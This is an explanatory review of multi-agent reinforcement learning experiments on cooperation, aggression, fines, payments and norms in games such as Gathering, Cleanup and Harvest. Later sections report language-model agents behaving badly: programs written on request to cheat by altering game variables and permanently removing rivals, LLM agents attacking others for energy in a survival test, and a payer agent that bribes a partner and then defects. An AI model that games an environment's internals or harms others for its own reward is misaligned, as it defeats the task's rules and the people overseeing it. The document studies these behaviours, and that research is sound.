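Removing another agent from the game is one of the strongest ways to influence it. Agents can do this temporarily in Gathering, one of two games in a 2017 study by Leibo and colleagues. Two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and a picked apple grows back at the same spot after a fixed number of steps. Either agent can fire a beam in the direction it faces, and two hits remove the other agent for a fixed time. Hits don't change either agent's score, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the other agent is gone.

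### When firing pays

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when that is worthwhile. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps, and lining up two hits takes 10 steps in which the shooter picks nothing. If both agents aim at each other, each has an even chance of succeeding first. With firing as defection, the average payoffs over the aiming and the removal together are:

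| Apple supply | Removal time | $R$ (neither fires) | $S$ (only the other fires) | $T$ (only this agent fires) | $P$ (both fire) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 per step | 25 steps | 10.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.6 per step | 10 steps | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 per step | 25 steps | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |

The payoffs in the top row form a prisoner's dilemma. Two peaceful agents pick 0.3 apples each per step, or 10.5 each over 35 steps. An agent that spends 10 steps aiming and then has 25 steps alone picks 12.5, while its victim picks 5 before it disappears. Firing gains the shooter 2 apples but lowers the pair's total by 3.5, because one agent can't keep up with the supply. If both fire, the total is 8.5 lower than if neither does.

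With a 10-step removal, the shooter's time alone is too short to make up for the time spent aiming. With a supply of 1 apple per step, neither agent slows the other down, so removing a peaceful rival doesn't let the shooter pick any more apples. An agent that expects an attack should still try to shoot first, since its payoff is 6.25 if it does and 5 if it doesn't. These payoffs make the bottom row a Stag Hunt, in which two peaceful agents have no reason to start a fight.

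Leibo and colleagues varied the same two quantities, how long an apple takes to grow back and how long a tagged agent stays away. Their agents were naive learners that each saw only part of the map and trained their own small neural network by Q-learning. Training lasted 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. They measured aggression by how often agents fired, relative to the time both were in play.

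Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and fired less where apples were abundant or removal was short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where the firing rate did change later, it almost always rose.

### Estimating a payoff table from trained policies

Firing in the real game is not a single decision with a known cost, so Leibo and colleagues estimated the four payoffs from trained policies:

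1. They trained agents under many combinations of apple supply and removal time.
2. They took policies from the games with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies from the games with scarce apples and long removals as defectors.
3. For each version of the game they wanted to classify, they drew policies from these two sets and matched them against each other for an episode.
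4. They entered the rewards in the matching cells of the payoff table.
5. They repeated the draws until the averages settled, then checked whether the four numbers met the conditions for a social dilemma.

Most versions of Gathering that met the conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove the other agent and take all the apples. Fear came from doing worse against an aggressive agent by not fighting back. Two aggressive agents usually took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had that time alone.

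The method reduces a large set of possible policies to two groups. Aggression varies by degree, however, and a moderately aggressive policy belongs to neither group. The table also shows the payoffs of learned policies but not how hard they were to learn, which mattered when Leibo and colleagues compared Gathering with Wolfpack.

### Hunting together in Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. A wolf that makes the catch alone gets $r_{\text{lone}}$. If both are within the radius, each gets the larger reward $r_{\text{team}}$. The rationale is that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one.

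Neither wolf can remove the other, but a wolf that rushes ahead can deprive a distant partner of its share. Cooperation means arriving together, which Leibo and colleagues measured by the average number of wolves near the prey at each capture. This number rose with both the team bonus and the capture radius. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. They either met first and then hunted as a pair, or one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived.

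The estimated payoffs for Wolfpack included all three classic dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Some versions of Wolfpack and Gathering therefore had the same type of payoff table. If only the type of table mattered, a change to the agents should push cooperation in the same direction in both games.

### Why larger networks had opposite effects

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with two sizes of neural network. Agents with the larger networks fired at their rivals more often in Gathering, but hunted alone less often in Wolfpack. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a plain-language account of the experiments, adds that the Gathering result held at every level of scarcity.

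The proposed explanation is that aggression was the harder skill to learn in Gathering, while cooperation was harder in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to remove the rival it has to track a moving target, line up with it and hit it twice. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf only has to follow the prey, while a cooperative wolf must also track its partner's position and time the capture. A larger network made the harder skill easier to learn, which led to more aggression in Gathering and more teamwork in Wolfpack.

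This fits the results, although the experiments varied network size rather than the difficulty of the skill. A more direct test would make aiming easier, for example by widening the beam, and check whether small networks then became as aggressive as large ones.

Two other changes to the agents had the same effect in both games. One was making them more patient. Agents with a higher discount factor defected more, although patience is often thought to favour cooperation. In Gathering, this is probably because firing brings a benefit only later, once the rival has gone. The effect disappeared when apples were so abundant that an agent could not pick them all.

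Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience helped agents in Gathering dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it, and gave agents in Wolfpack more chances to learn to coordinate.

### What two players leave out

With two players, the apples that a victim would have picked go to the shooter or to nobody. In a larger group, bystanders can pick them too. The shooter still does all the aiming but gets only part of the benefit, so removing a rival can become a service to the others. A two-player game cannot show this, or whether an agent could keep several others away from a resource.

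Agents in Gathering also can't do lasting damage to the apple supply. Apples grow back on a timer no matter how many the agents pick, so removing a rival can't protect the supply. Removing a rival can protect it in the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, where overpicked patches stop growing back, and the time-out beam helped the group recover. Agents in that game first learned to use the beam when apples were very scarce, then when apples were increasingly plentiful.

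To study exclusion more closely, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to hold a territory. It stayed within a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them out and collected more apples than they did. It left enough apples in its territory for the supply to last, while the eleven others stripped most of the remaining map. An agent alone on a small map had also learned to harvest sustainably. In both cases, the agent would later pick the apples it left, whereas in a shared area others could take them.

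Exclusion protected part of the resource but made rewards less equal. In a further experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve agents the beam and varied the walls around four regions of the map. Rewards were more unequal where each region had a single entrance, because the first agent to learn to guard one could keep most of the apples inside for a long time. That lead eventually faded on the basic map with single entrances, but when one region was also richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. Learning first gave no such advantage where regions had several entrances or no walls.

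Four payoffs cannot describe a choice among twelve agents, so Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams comparing agents that used the beam with agents that did not. After 500 episodes, each additional agent that gave up the beam lowered the rewards of all the others, including those that did not use it. Using the beam therefore benefited the group at that stage, as one would expect if bystanders share the apples that become available when an agent is removed.

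After 3,000 episodes, an agent always earned more by using the beam, whatever the others did, so the stable outcome was for everyone to use it. But the average reward was highest when seven agents did not use it. Removing rivals helped the group up to a point, and the agents had an incentive to go beyond that point. Once more than five agents had given up the beam, each additional agent that gave it up helped those still using it and hurt the others that had stopped.

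Later results make the 2017 recovery look less dependable. Guo and colleagues trained agents on newer versions of the commons game, including one with apples in two rooms that an agent can defend from a single entrance. Agents trained only on their own reward had a collective return of 71 with the rooms and 67 on an open map, compared with 338 and 420 when all agents shared one reward. Neither the beam nor the walls prevented the低 returns of the agents with individual rewards. The learning method and maps differ from those of Perolat and colleagues, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

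Walls did help once agents gave some weight to one another's points. When each agent valued another agent's points a quarter as much as its own, the return rose to 191 with the rooms but only to 70 on the open map. Guo and colleagues suggest that holding back is harder where nothing divides the apples. They also observed that a single greedy agent did severe damage on the open map, while the same damage on the map with rooms took more than one, because an agent that had emptied one room had to find its way into the other.

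### Language models that write the policies

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), a language model writes a short Python program that chooses an agent's actions in Gathering, replacing millions of steps of trial and error. Ten agents run copies of the program in a version of the game with about 120 apple spots. Apples take 25 steps to regrow, and a removed agent stays out for 25 steps. The model revises the program three times, after seeing the results each time. Its instructions are to maximize the reward per agent.

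Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the best programs, which collected 4.59 apples per step across the group, with an equality score of 0.97. The sustained maximum is about 4.8, since 120 spots can each supply one apple every 25 steps, so these agents picked nearly every available apple. A basic Q-learning agent scored 0.77, and a hand-written rule of walking to the nearest apple scored 1.29. However, the programs had a large information advantage because they could read the whole map, including every agent's position, while the agents of Leibo and colleagues saw only their surroundings.

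Some of the programs never fired the beam. At every step, they assigned each cell to the agent with the shortest path to it. Each agent then collected apples in its own area or waited beside a spot where one would soon grow back. Because all the agents followed the same assignment, they kept separate territories without using force.

Gallego found these peaceful programs when the model received scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace after each attempt. When it received only the average reward, it also wrote programs that divided the map into fixed strips and had elaborate combat rules, such as chasing an agent that had already been hit once. Gallego argues that fighting wasted actions. The totals are weak evidence for that, because Gemini's programs scored almost the same with either kind of feedback (4.59 and 4.58). Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs averaged 3.53 with the extra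 scores and 3.47 without, but individual results with the extra scores ranged from 1.60 to 4.58.

More importantly, the experiment removes the reason to defect. If ten agents run the same program, any agent that attacks another is attacking a copy of itself, and the average reward counts the victims' losses as well as the shooter's gains. Gallego (2026) notes in a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, that sharing one program turns the dilemma into a coordination problem. In that study, an AI agent rewrote the instructions and tools given to the program-writing model for a four-agent Gathering game. It added the advice never to fire, on the grounds that every agent runs the same code. Programs written by both Gemini and Claude then reached about 2.5 apples per step, with equality of at least 0.96. These results show that language models can find an efficient, peaceful arrangement,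 but not whether it would survive an agent running different code.

The earlier paper includes one test with a deviating agent, in Cleanup. Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write programs that cheat by altering the game's internal variables. One program put all nine rivals in permanent time-out. Against rivals that picked apples but never cleaned the river, this raised the cheating agent's reward from 17 to 103. Against rivals that also cleaned well, the agent earned 104 without the attack and 103 with it. Removing those rivals ended the competition for apples but left nobody else to clean the river.

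*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) reintroduces the conflict of interest on a larger scale. Language models write some strategies under selfish instructions and others under collective ones. Simulations then mix the two in different proportions to track how the group's welfare falls as the selfish share grows. These mixtures test more directly whether cooperation withstands exploitation than a game among identical copies does.

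Language models can also act as the agents, choosing each action. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed models from 2024 and 2025 in a grid world where agents need energy to stay alive and can share it or kill one another for it. The prompt described these actions but set no goal. Agents shared when energy was abundant. In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no energy source in the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while two Claude models and three other OpenAI models never did.

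Scarcity was associated with aggression here too, but these agents had not learned from repeated play that attacking brings rewards. The reported rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model and condition. The prompt's wording also strongly affected some models. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, although the rules and the energy at stake were the same.

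## Fines and payments between agents

An agent in Gathering fires at its rival to have the apples to itself for a while. The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest doesn't give this advantage, because the target stays in play. If the fine teaches the target to leave more apples growing, all five agents benefit, but only the one that fired gives up reward to fire. An agent that learns only from its own reward therefore has little reason to fine anyone, so researchers who want fines to support cooperation have to give agents another reason to use them.

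### Agents that dislike inequality

Hughes and colleagues took a motive from behavioural economics, where experiments suggest that many people dislike unequal outcomes. They trained each agent on a subjective reward:

$$u^i_t = r^i_t - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\Big[\alpha_i \max(0,\, e^j_t - e^i_t) + \beta_i \max(0,\, e^i_t - e^j_t)\Big].$$

The $\alpha_i$ term penalises an agent for having less than others, and the $\beta_i$ term penalises it for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt, respectively. Agents rarely pick apples on the same step, so the formula compares smoothed rewards, $e^j_t = r^j_t + \gamma\lambda\, e^j_{t-1}$, in which older rewards fade. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.97$, a steady 1 point per step builds up to a smoothed reward of about 33. The strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

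Envy gives an agent a reason to fine others. Suppose that one of five agents has a smoothed reward 8 points above the other four, which are level. An envious agent among the four loses $\frac{5}{4} \times 8 = 10$ points on every step. If it fines the leader, it gives up 1 point and loses another 3.75 because it is now 1 point behind the other three. But the leader drops by 50 points, so the envious agent no longer loses the 10. It gains more than it loses within a single step, although the fine has produced no apples and the group has lost 51 points.

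Guilt needs no fine, because it makes taking more than others less attractive in the first place.

### Why guilt helped in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents reached a large collective return, with two of them consistently cleaning the river, but envy didn't help. In Harvest, five guilty agents did only slightly better than ordinary ones. Envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the others for overpicking, which kept the apples from running out.

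Part of the explanation is that cooperation requires different behavior in each game. In Cleanup, a guilty agent can quickly learn that cleaning lets others catch up, because it makes apples grow for them. A fine punishes an agent for staying in the field but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked, and a fine straight after a greedy pick discourages that act. Guilt is a noisier signal there because it depends on the constantly changing arrangement of apples.

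Hughes and colleagues found that delaying the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest eliminated its benefit. They conclude that the signals work largely by giving agents immediate feedback about the long-term consequences of greed.

The order in which agents learn also matters. In a simple model from the supplement by Hughes and colleagues, a cooperator earns $c$ per step and a defector earns a larger amount, $d$. If $x$ of $N$ agents cooperate, a defector is ahead of the group average by $(d - c)x/N$. If guilt takes away $k$ points for every point it is ahead, cooperating becomes the better choice only when $kx/N > 1$. With five agents and $k = 3$, this requires at least two cooperators. Guilt therefore works only if several agents happen to cooperate early, which they do in Cleanup. In Harvest, agents first learn to pick fast, so they have little to feel guilty about, but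 there are many defectors to fine.

Envious agents in Harvest kept far more apples growing than ordinary agents did, but the group lost a huge amount to fines. Guilty agents avoided that loss, but a selfish agent can benefit from their work without contributing, so the approach works only if nearly the whole group is guilty.

### Learning what to pay

Paying an agent to cooperate transfers reward from the giver to the recipient, whereas a fine destroys reward. The simplest way to allow payments, known as gifting, is to add an action that sends a reward to another agent. Gifting is hard to learn because the recipient changes its behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes, while ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with the rewards that follow it in the same episode.

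Learning to Incentivize Others, or LIO, addresses this delay. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent two parts: a policy for playing the game, and an incentive function that decides how much to pay each other agent for what it does. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Agent $j$ receives its game reward plus the payments from the others.
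2. Agent $j$ updates its policy parameters in the usual way, $\hat\theta^j = \theta^j + \rho\, \nabla_{\theta^j} J^j$, where $J^j$ is its expected return including payments and $\rho$ is the learning rate.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Agent $i$ adjusts the parameters $\eta^i$ of its incentive function to raise its own game reward in that new episode, minus a weighted cost for what it paid in the old one.

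The last step needs to know how a payment changed the giver's later reward. The payment acts through the recipient's update, so the chain rule splits the answer into two factors:

$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(\nabla_{\eta^i} \hat\theta^j\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i.$$

One factor is how much the payment changed $j$'s policy, and the other is how much that change benefited $i$. Both can be computed because the update in step 2 is a formula that includes the payment.

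The Escape Room, a game that Yang, Li and colleagues designed, illustrates these factors. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. An agent that goes to the door while nobody pulls the lever also loses 1 point. Suppose agent $i$ always goes to the door, and agent $j$ pulls the lever half the time and otherwise stays put. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a standard way of turning a single parameter into a probability, raising $i$'s payment for a pull by 1 point raises $j$'s chance of pulling by about 0.006 after one update. Each pull leaves $i$ 11 points better off before the payment, because it earns 10 instead of losing 1, so the expected gain is about 0.07 points. The extra payment reduces $i$'s expected reward by 0.5 points, because $i$ makes it whenever $j$ pulls.

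One update thus recovers only about a seventh of the payment, even though repeated payments above 1 point would eventually lead $j$ to pull nearly every time. The incentive function shrinks towards zero before the payments can take effect, unless the cost has a low weight. Yang, Li and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest looking ahead over several of the recipient's updates.

Over 20 runs, LIO agents still came close to the best possible totals, which are 9 points for pairs and 8 for groups of three, in which two must pull the lever. Agents without payments ended with negative totals. Agents with an ordinary gifting action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely from run to run.

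LIO also worked in Cleanup on small maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 cells. One agent learned to clean the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their combined reward approached that of agents trained centrally to maximise the joint reward, and exceeded that of inequity-averse agents. To see what the picker was paying for, Yang, Li and colleagues paired it with scripted agents. At several points in training, it paid much more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Late in training it paid for misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed and it had stopped distinguishing misses from successful cleaning.

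Payments can also serve the payer at the group's expense. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents learned to cooperate, for a joint reward near −2. When one LIO agent played against an ordinary learner that could not refuse payments, the LIO agent paid the learner to cooperate and then defected. The joint reward fell to about −3.

### Enforcing a useful rule and a pointless one

A group that punishes needs some shared idea of what deserves punishment. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues supplied the rule themselves and studied how agents learned to enforce and obey it.

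Eight agents at a time collect berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour are poisonous. An agent that eats one gets only 1 point per berry, starting 100 steps later. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly tell which one caused the drop. In some groups, eating a poisonous berry also breaks a taboo, and the other agents then see the offender marked in a different colour. Agents can hit each other with a punishing beam, and the target loses 35 points. The agent using the beam gains 15 points if the target is marked and loses 20 if it is not.

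Agents learned to avoid the poison only with a taboo, and the group's total reward ended higher with it, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. A correct punishment takes 20 points from the group, and each berry eaten while poisoned wastes 3, so a punishment has to stop agents from eating about seven berries while poisoned to make up for the points it takes.

Some groups also had a taboo on a harmless berry. For a period in the middle of training, these groups earned more than groups with only the useful taboo, even though punishing agents for eating the harmless berry had no direct benefit. The difference was statistically significant in three of ten periods, and in two after a correction for testing all ten.

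Köster and colleagues propose that the pointless rule helps by giving agents practice at punishing. With more taboos, there are more offenders to punish early in training, and chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. Once punishment is swift and reliable, agents learn more quickly to avoid the poison. When the researchers placed single agents in an empty room with a marked agent, those trained with the pointless rule punished it sooner. Among the 15 groups with only the useful rule, those that punished more early on tended to be poisoned less later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker among groups with both rules (−0.39) and could have been chance.

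*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) gave an earlier explanation, based on information instead of practice. In its formal model, groups with more pointless rules earn more if the rules impose no burden, because members get more chances to see whether the group still enforces its rules.

In the berry game, the pointless rule's advantage in total reward didn't last, although the agents continued to avoid poison better. In a 2021 manuscript of the study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues suggest that the burden of maintaining a useless rule, or slower and more cautious movement, may have cancelled the benefit. Pointless rules are therefore useful only as training, while agents still have something to learn from them.

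The experiment also leaves out much of what makes cooperation hard. Berries were plentiful, so the agents did not compete for them, and avoiding poison was in each agent's own interest. The taboo helped them learn to act in that interest, not to sacrifice it for the group.

### When agents learn the rule from one another

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that develop their own rule for what to punish. Every agent sees a public record of who could have punished whom, what the situation looked like and whether the punishment took place. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. The agent earns a small bonus for punishing when the classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing when it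 does not.

In one of their games, agents plant and eat red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the larger its share of all the berries. The group does best by settling on one colour, but half the agents get double reward from red and the other half from green. Planting also takes time away from eating, so agents are tempted to leave it to others. In a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one kind.

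Agents with the classifier were better at settling on one colour or one kind of pollution, and their collective return rose even after counting the penalties from punishment. They punished about as often as agents without the classifier in the berry game and more often in Cleanup, but they were more likely to target agents that went against the emerging pattern.

That pattern could be bad. Some groups settled on blue, which was no agent's first choice. Chance events in early planting and punishing were enough to start the process, and the bonus for agreeing with the group then reinforced it. An agent that planted red in such a group was helping it towards a better outcome, but was more likely to be punished than one that planted blue.

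Continued training of the classifier may also have led agents to punish cooperators. In most experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training it after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in Cleanup, the collective return rose sharply and then collapsed. They suggest that once most agents were cooperating, stray hits landed mainly on cooperators, and the classifier learned to recommend punishing them. Alternatively, it may have forgotten how to recognise free-riding because it no longer saw any. The experiments did not separate these explanations.

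The other methods protect cooperators to different degrees. Under the formula of Hughes and colleagues, an envious agent has a reason to fine any agent that is ahead of it, including one that harvested carefully. They suggest that fines in Harvest may still fall mostly on defectors, because moving away from an agent that fines can itself leave apples to grow, and because agents that fine may avoid fining one another when the target could retaliate. In the berry game of Köster and colleagues, agents often hit innocent agents at random at first, but soon learned to stop because they lost 20 points for each such hit. They stopped fastest in groups without taboos, where no hit earned points.

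### Who pays for enforcement

The immediate effects of these acts differ greatly, before any change in later behaviour:

| Act | User | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine in Cleanup or Harvest (Hughes and colleagues) | −1 | −50 | −51 |
| Punishing an unmarked agent (Köster and colleagues) | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Punishing a marked agent (Köster and colleagues) | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Payment of 2 points, counted in full (Yang, Li and colleagues) | −2 | +2 | 0 |

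Only the reward for punishing a marked agent makes enforcement directly benefit the punisher. It removes the problem of who will sacrifice their own reward to punish others, but only because the researchers wrote it into the game. Without it, an agent that cooperates and leaves the punishing to others does better than one that punishes.

*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) analyses this cost in a prisoner's dilemma where agents don't learn by trial and error, but successful strategies spread through the population. Suppose a share $y$ of the population defects, and an agent loses $\epsilon$ points each time it punishes a defector or rewards a cooperator. A punisher then earns $\epsilon y$ less than a cooperator who does neither, and a rewarder earns $\epsilon(1 - y)$ less. As cooperation spreads, the punisher's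 loss therefore shrinks and the rewarder's grows. With $\epsilon = 1$ and 10% defectors, the punisher loses 0.1 points and the rewarder loses 0.9.

In their results, punishment increased cooperation most, but rewards were better for total welfare. Punishment takes value from both parties, while a reward adds value if the recipient gains more than the giver loses. That assumption does not hold for a plain transfer of points. An outside institution improved both cooperation and welfare by subsidising agents that punished or rewarded others, but subsidising agents that only cooperated had little effect.

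### Environments without fines or payments

Many environments give agents no way to change one another's rewards. The two agents in the corridor, for example, can block or make way, but neither can fine the other for lingering in the gap. Adding fines or payments creates a different game, and cooperation in that game doesn't show that the agents could have cooperated in the original one.

Yang, Li and colleagues reply that side payments are feasible in many real settings. Their method, LIO, also needs a lot of information, since the giver must know how the recipient learns. When each agent instead estimated the other's policy from its behaviour, LIO still solved the Escape Room, but more slowly. Even then, the giver had to know the recipient's observations and game rewards.

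Guilt works even when agents cannot change others' rewards, but the agents of Hughes and colleagues must see everyone's smoothed reward at every step. Vinitsky and colleagues object that companies may want to keep their agents' rewards private and that people cannot publish theirs. Drivers can still punish one another by honking, however. In Vinitsky and colleagues' framework, a punishment can subtract points directly, delay the target's future rewards or make them less likely. The first hit in their games only freezes the target for 25 steps, but another hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points.

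Agents also need to know who deserves punishment, and the games give them this information. Köster and colleagues mark offenders. In the games of Vinitsky and colleagues, agents take the colour of the work they last did, or turn grey after eating. A public record of punishments helps further. When each agent could learn only from the punishments it saw itself, the group still did better than without the classifier, but not as well as with the public record.

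## Rewarding agents for influence in Cleanup and Harvest

Guilt, envy and payments all require information that agents may not have, such as one another's rewards or learning rules. Jaques and colleagues looked for a motive that requires less, and gave agents extra reward for changing what other agents do. In one version, an agent can work out this reward just by watching the others act. Agents earn it whether or not the change is good for anyone. Even so, groups trained with this reward collected more apples in both Cleanup and Harvest than groups trained only on their own apples and fines.

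### How the reward works

At each step, agent $k$ learns from the reward

$$r^k_t = \alpha\, e^k_t + \beta\, c^k_t.$$

Here $e^k_t$ is the environmental reward from apples and fines, and $c^k_t$ is the influence score, which measures how far $k$'s action shifted the other agents' action probabilities from their average over the actions $k$ could have taken. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each part counts. Jaques and colleagues used a curriculum, gradually raising $\beta$ during training, so agents at first learned mostly from apples.

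The weights determine how many apples influence is worth. In the corridor example, stepping aside and blocking each scored 0.37 nats when $k$ did both equally often. With $\alpha = 1$ and the values of $\beta$ that worked best for agents that predict one another's behaviour, either act would be worth 0.23 apples in Cleanup and 0.93 in Harvest. An agent in Harvest that gave up an apple to influence one neighbour this much would therefore lose only the equivalent of 0.07 apples.

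Jaques and colleagues had two reasons to expect a reward for influence to help. Coordination requires influence, since two agents that move an object together have to respond to each other. Influence can also make learning less noisy, because an agent can more easily predict a partner that responds to its actions than one that acts independently. But both reasons apply equally to harmful influence, since an agent that always flees when another approaches is also responsive and predictable.

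In the basic version, where the training program has access to every agent's policy, only some agents, called influencers, earn the extra reward. With five agents, one influencer worked best in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

In the other version, each agent works out its influence from its own predictions of the other agents' actions. An extra branch of its neural network makes these predictions and is trained by comparing them with what the others actually do. All five agents can earn the reward this way.

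### An agent whose movements became signals

To find out what influencers had learned, Jaques and colleagues watched recordings of high-scoring groups. In one Cleanup group with a single influencer, the other four agents wandered while they waited for apples to grow. The influencer stood still unless it was going after an apple.

When the influencer set off, a neighbour could infer that there was an apple, even if the neighbour could not see it. Turning away could also be informative. In one recorded moment, an agent that had been cleaning the river could not see whether any apples had grown. The influencer, which could see the whole field, turned away from the field, so the cleaner could infer that there was nothing to collect yet.

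An agent with no influence reward has little reason to behave like this, because a neighbour that learns about an apple may take it. The influence reward compensates for that risk. The group benefits because agents waste less time walking between the river and an empty field. This matters in Cleanup because an agent can't clean and pick at the same time.

The signals could influence other agents only because they were useful. If the influencer had moved at random, its neighbours would have had no reason to react, and its influence score would have stayed low. This partly answers the objection that the reward treats help and harm equally, because a misleading signal should lose its effect over time if agents are free to ignore it. The argument doesn't apply to blocking or fining, which agents cannot ignore.

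Jaques and colleagues saw a similar effect in Harvest but don't report how many groups developed such a code. The best Cleanup setting also gave the influence reward to the agents being influenced, so those four agents had an incentive to respond to the influencer even when responding brought them no apples.

### Higher returns, but a different winner in each game

The final collective returns were:

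| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No influence reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with a model of the other agents | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence reward beat the baseline in both games, but the version in which agents model one another did best in Cleanup and worst in Harvest. In Cleanup, its agents earned more than four times as much as the baseline agents and about twice as much as those trained with the basic version. In Harvest, they earned only 21% more than the baseline agents, while those trained with the basic version earned more than twice as much as the baseline.

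The comparison with inequity aversion also depends on the game. Only the influence agents with models of the others did better than inequity-averse agents in Cleanup, and only the other two versions did better in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues write of the agents with models that influence surpassed the earlier results in both games. Their final figures support this for Cleanup but not for Harvest, where these agents scored 588 and the inequity-averse agents scored 750.

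The versions differ in several ways, so the table doesn't show why the agents with models fell behind the other two versions in Harvest. One possible cause is the rule that an agent is rewarded for influence only over agents it can see. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage agents to stay close together, and defend it as reasonable because people also like company. But in Harvest, agents do better if they spread out over the apples. Jaques and colleagues also describe earlier work in which a game adversary built to gain power over a player's next state mostly stayed near the player. An experiment that varied only the viewing distance could test whether crowding explains the low score in Harvest.

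Yang, Li and colleagues compared learning speed using the published curves for Cleanup. Inequity-averse agents reached about 250 within 160 million steps, whereas influence agents had reached 200 after 300 million. Since their own incentive method had beaten inequity aversion, they argued that it probably beats influence as well. But the influence curve they used was for the basic version, not for the agents that ended at 392.

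### What the control groups rule out

Agents in the basic version had access to other agents' actions even when those agents were out of view. That information alone might have improved their results, so Jaques and colleagues trained a control group with the same information but no influence reward. It did better than the baseline but worse than the groups with the reward.

The experiment with agents that model others had a similar control group, which learned to predict other agents but received no influence reward. Learning to predict others can improve an agent's network even if the agent never uses the predictions, because the network has to represent what the others are doing. The control group's performance again fell between that of the baseline and the influence agents.

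These controls separate the effect of the reward from that of the information and model components that come with it, but they don't show that the reward has to be for influence. Any extra reward changes how agents spend their time. In Harvest, agents that spend less time picking apples give them more time to grow back, whatever they do instead. A control group with a reward of similar size for something unrelated to the other agents would have tested whether influence matters.

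### Tuning, seeds and discarded runs

For each method, Jaques and colleagues tried many random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and reported the best one with five random seeds, or training runs that differ only by chance. They searched equally widely over the settings that all methods share, but the influence versions had more settings to adjust, including $\beta$, the number of influencers, the length of the curriculum and the formula for comparing probabilities.

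Picking the best of many noisy results overstates how good a method is, and the overstatement grows with the number of combinations tried. To address this, Jaques and colleagues also averaged the best five combinations for each method, with five seeds each, and the influence agents still did better. Their advantage therefore doesn't depend on one lucky combination, although it may still require careful tuning.

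The best settings also differed greatly between the games. For agents with models, $\beta$ was 0.62 in Cleanup and 2.52 in Harvest, and the curriculum lasted 40 million steps in Cleanup and 226 million in Harvest. Anyone using the influence reward in a new game would have to tune these values again. Tuning requires measuring the collective return, even though the agents can compute the reward without seeing one another's scores.

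In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues left out every run in which one agent never learned to pick apples, as Hughes and colleagues had done. An idle agent leaves more apples for the rest, so excluding these runs probably lowered the reported totals. It also left fewer runs to average. Jaques and colleagues don't say how many runs they removed for each method.

*Gossip Agents* (2026), which studies a version of Harvest with a time-out beam, attributes the sustainable harvests in earlier experiments to agents excluding competitors rather than to voluntary restraint. An agent that picks very little affects the apple supply in much the same way as one that others have removed. The filter catches agents that never learned to pick but would miss one that learned to pick only occasionally.

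The influence agents also scored higher when Jaques and colleagues weighted each group's return by equality. This weighting penalizes inequality only mildly, because one idle agent beside four equal earners lowers the weighted return by just a fifth. A group whose total return rises by more than a quarter when one member is idle therefore still scores higher than an equal group. With one idle agent, a total of 1,073 would fall to a weighted score of 858, still above the inequity-averse agents' unweighted 750.

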